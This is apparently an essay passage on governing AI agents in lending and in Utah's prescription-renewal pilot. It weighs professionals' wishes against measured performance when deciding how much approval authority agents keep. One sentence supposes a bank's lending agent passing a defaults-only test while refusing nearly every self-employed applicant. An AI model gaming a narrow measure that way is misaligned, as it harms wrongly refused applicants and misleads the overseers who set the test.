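If the agent moves to on-the-loop supervision, the bank should keep reviewing a random sample of its decisions and decide in advance which changes would bring back the approval step. A new underlying model should be one of them, because the agent's earlier record comes from a different system.

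### Whose judgement should govern deployment?

If the agent meets all these tests but the officers still want to approve each loan, people disagree about whether workers' stated wishes or measured performance should decide. People in Utah have debated this publicly.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the prescription pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. It added that each phase would begin only after the previous one had shown consistent safety.

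The best reason to follow professionals' wishes is that they know things the measurements don't capture. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, said he often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous for patients who develop stomach ulcers. The pilot's 91% agreement rate doesn't address his objection, because the reviewing doctors saw only what the AI had asked about. The state could test the objection by having doctors independently examine a random sample of patients whose prescriptions the AI would renew, and counting how often they find something it missed.

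There is some evidence that listening to workers improves how companies use AI. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a company that set its employees a target for using an AI assistant. Employees' feedback revealed that the target was a substantial burden and that many were gaming it. After the company lowered the target, work-related use did not fall to a comparable degree, and sales rose among the employees whose individual output the researchers could observe. The usage figures alone would have made the original policy look like a success. However, the study measured how much people used an assistant, so it doesn't show that workers are right about which decisions an agent should make.

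Other support for involving workers is weaker. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) argues that the gains from AI depend on giving workers the authority to override it and a way to improve it through feedback, but it does little to test this claim. In Salesforce's release, the online marketplace hipages says that before introducing agents, it asked staff which tasks were repetitive and which needed a human, but this is a customer's success story in a vendor's publicity. Microsoft has formalised workers' involvement in Australia by signing an agreement with the national union council on the design of AI tools and rules, according to KY Free Press' *Aussies are using AI at home but want rules at work*.

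Those who would rely on measured performance can reply that stated wishes are an unreliable guide, since the polls showed that answers change with the wording and the options. In WORKBank, what workers wanted automated was only weakly related to what experts thought AI could do. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, concludes that people give its models less freedom in practice than the models can handle. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that having people check code is no longer worthwhile, because developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it and AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer defects for them to find. If the claim about defects is right, the rule for approval also favours dropping human review, but a company would have to measure how many defects its own reviewers still catch.

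The more important reply is that if an agent makes better lending decisions than the loan officer, granting her wish to keep approving them harms the applicants she wrongly refuses, who have no say in it. A professional's preference is a good reason to protect her from blame and let her keep practising her skills, but a much weaker reason to give other people worse decisions.

But good performance only shows that an agent does well on what someone has measured, and the party that wants to deploy the agent usually chooses the measure. If a bank counted only defaults, its agent could pass the bank's test while refusing nearly every self-employed applicant. Performance also can't settle whether a person is owed a human decision.

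Once the rights of the people affected are secure, I'd give measured performance more weight in deciding how much authority an agent gets. I'd also give professionals a real say in what the tests measure. The officers would help decide what counts as an error and which cases the agent must escalate, and could demand a test when they think the agent is missing something. They could also refuse to sign for decisions they have no time to read. If the agent passed tests they had helped design, their continued reluctance would not be enough to keep the approval step for small loans. Utah has moved some way towards this arrangement. The state has set up a joint working group with the medical board, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now promises on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that outside evaluators will vet new proposals before anyone signs an agreement.
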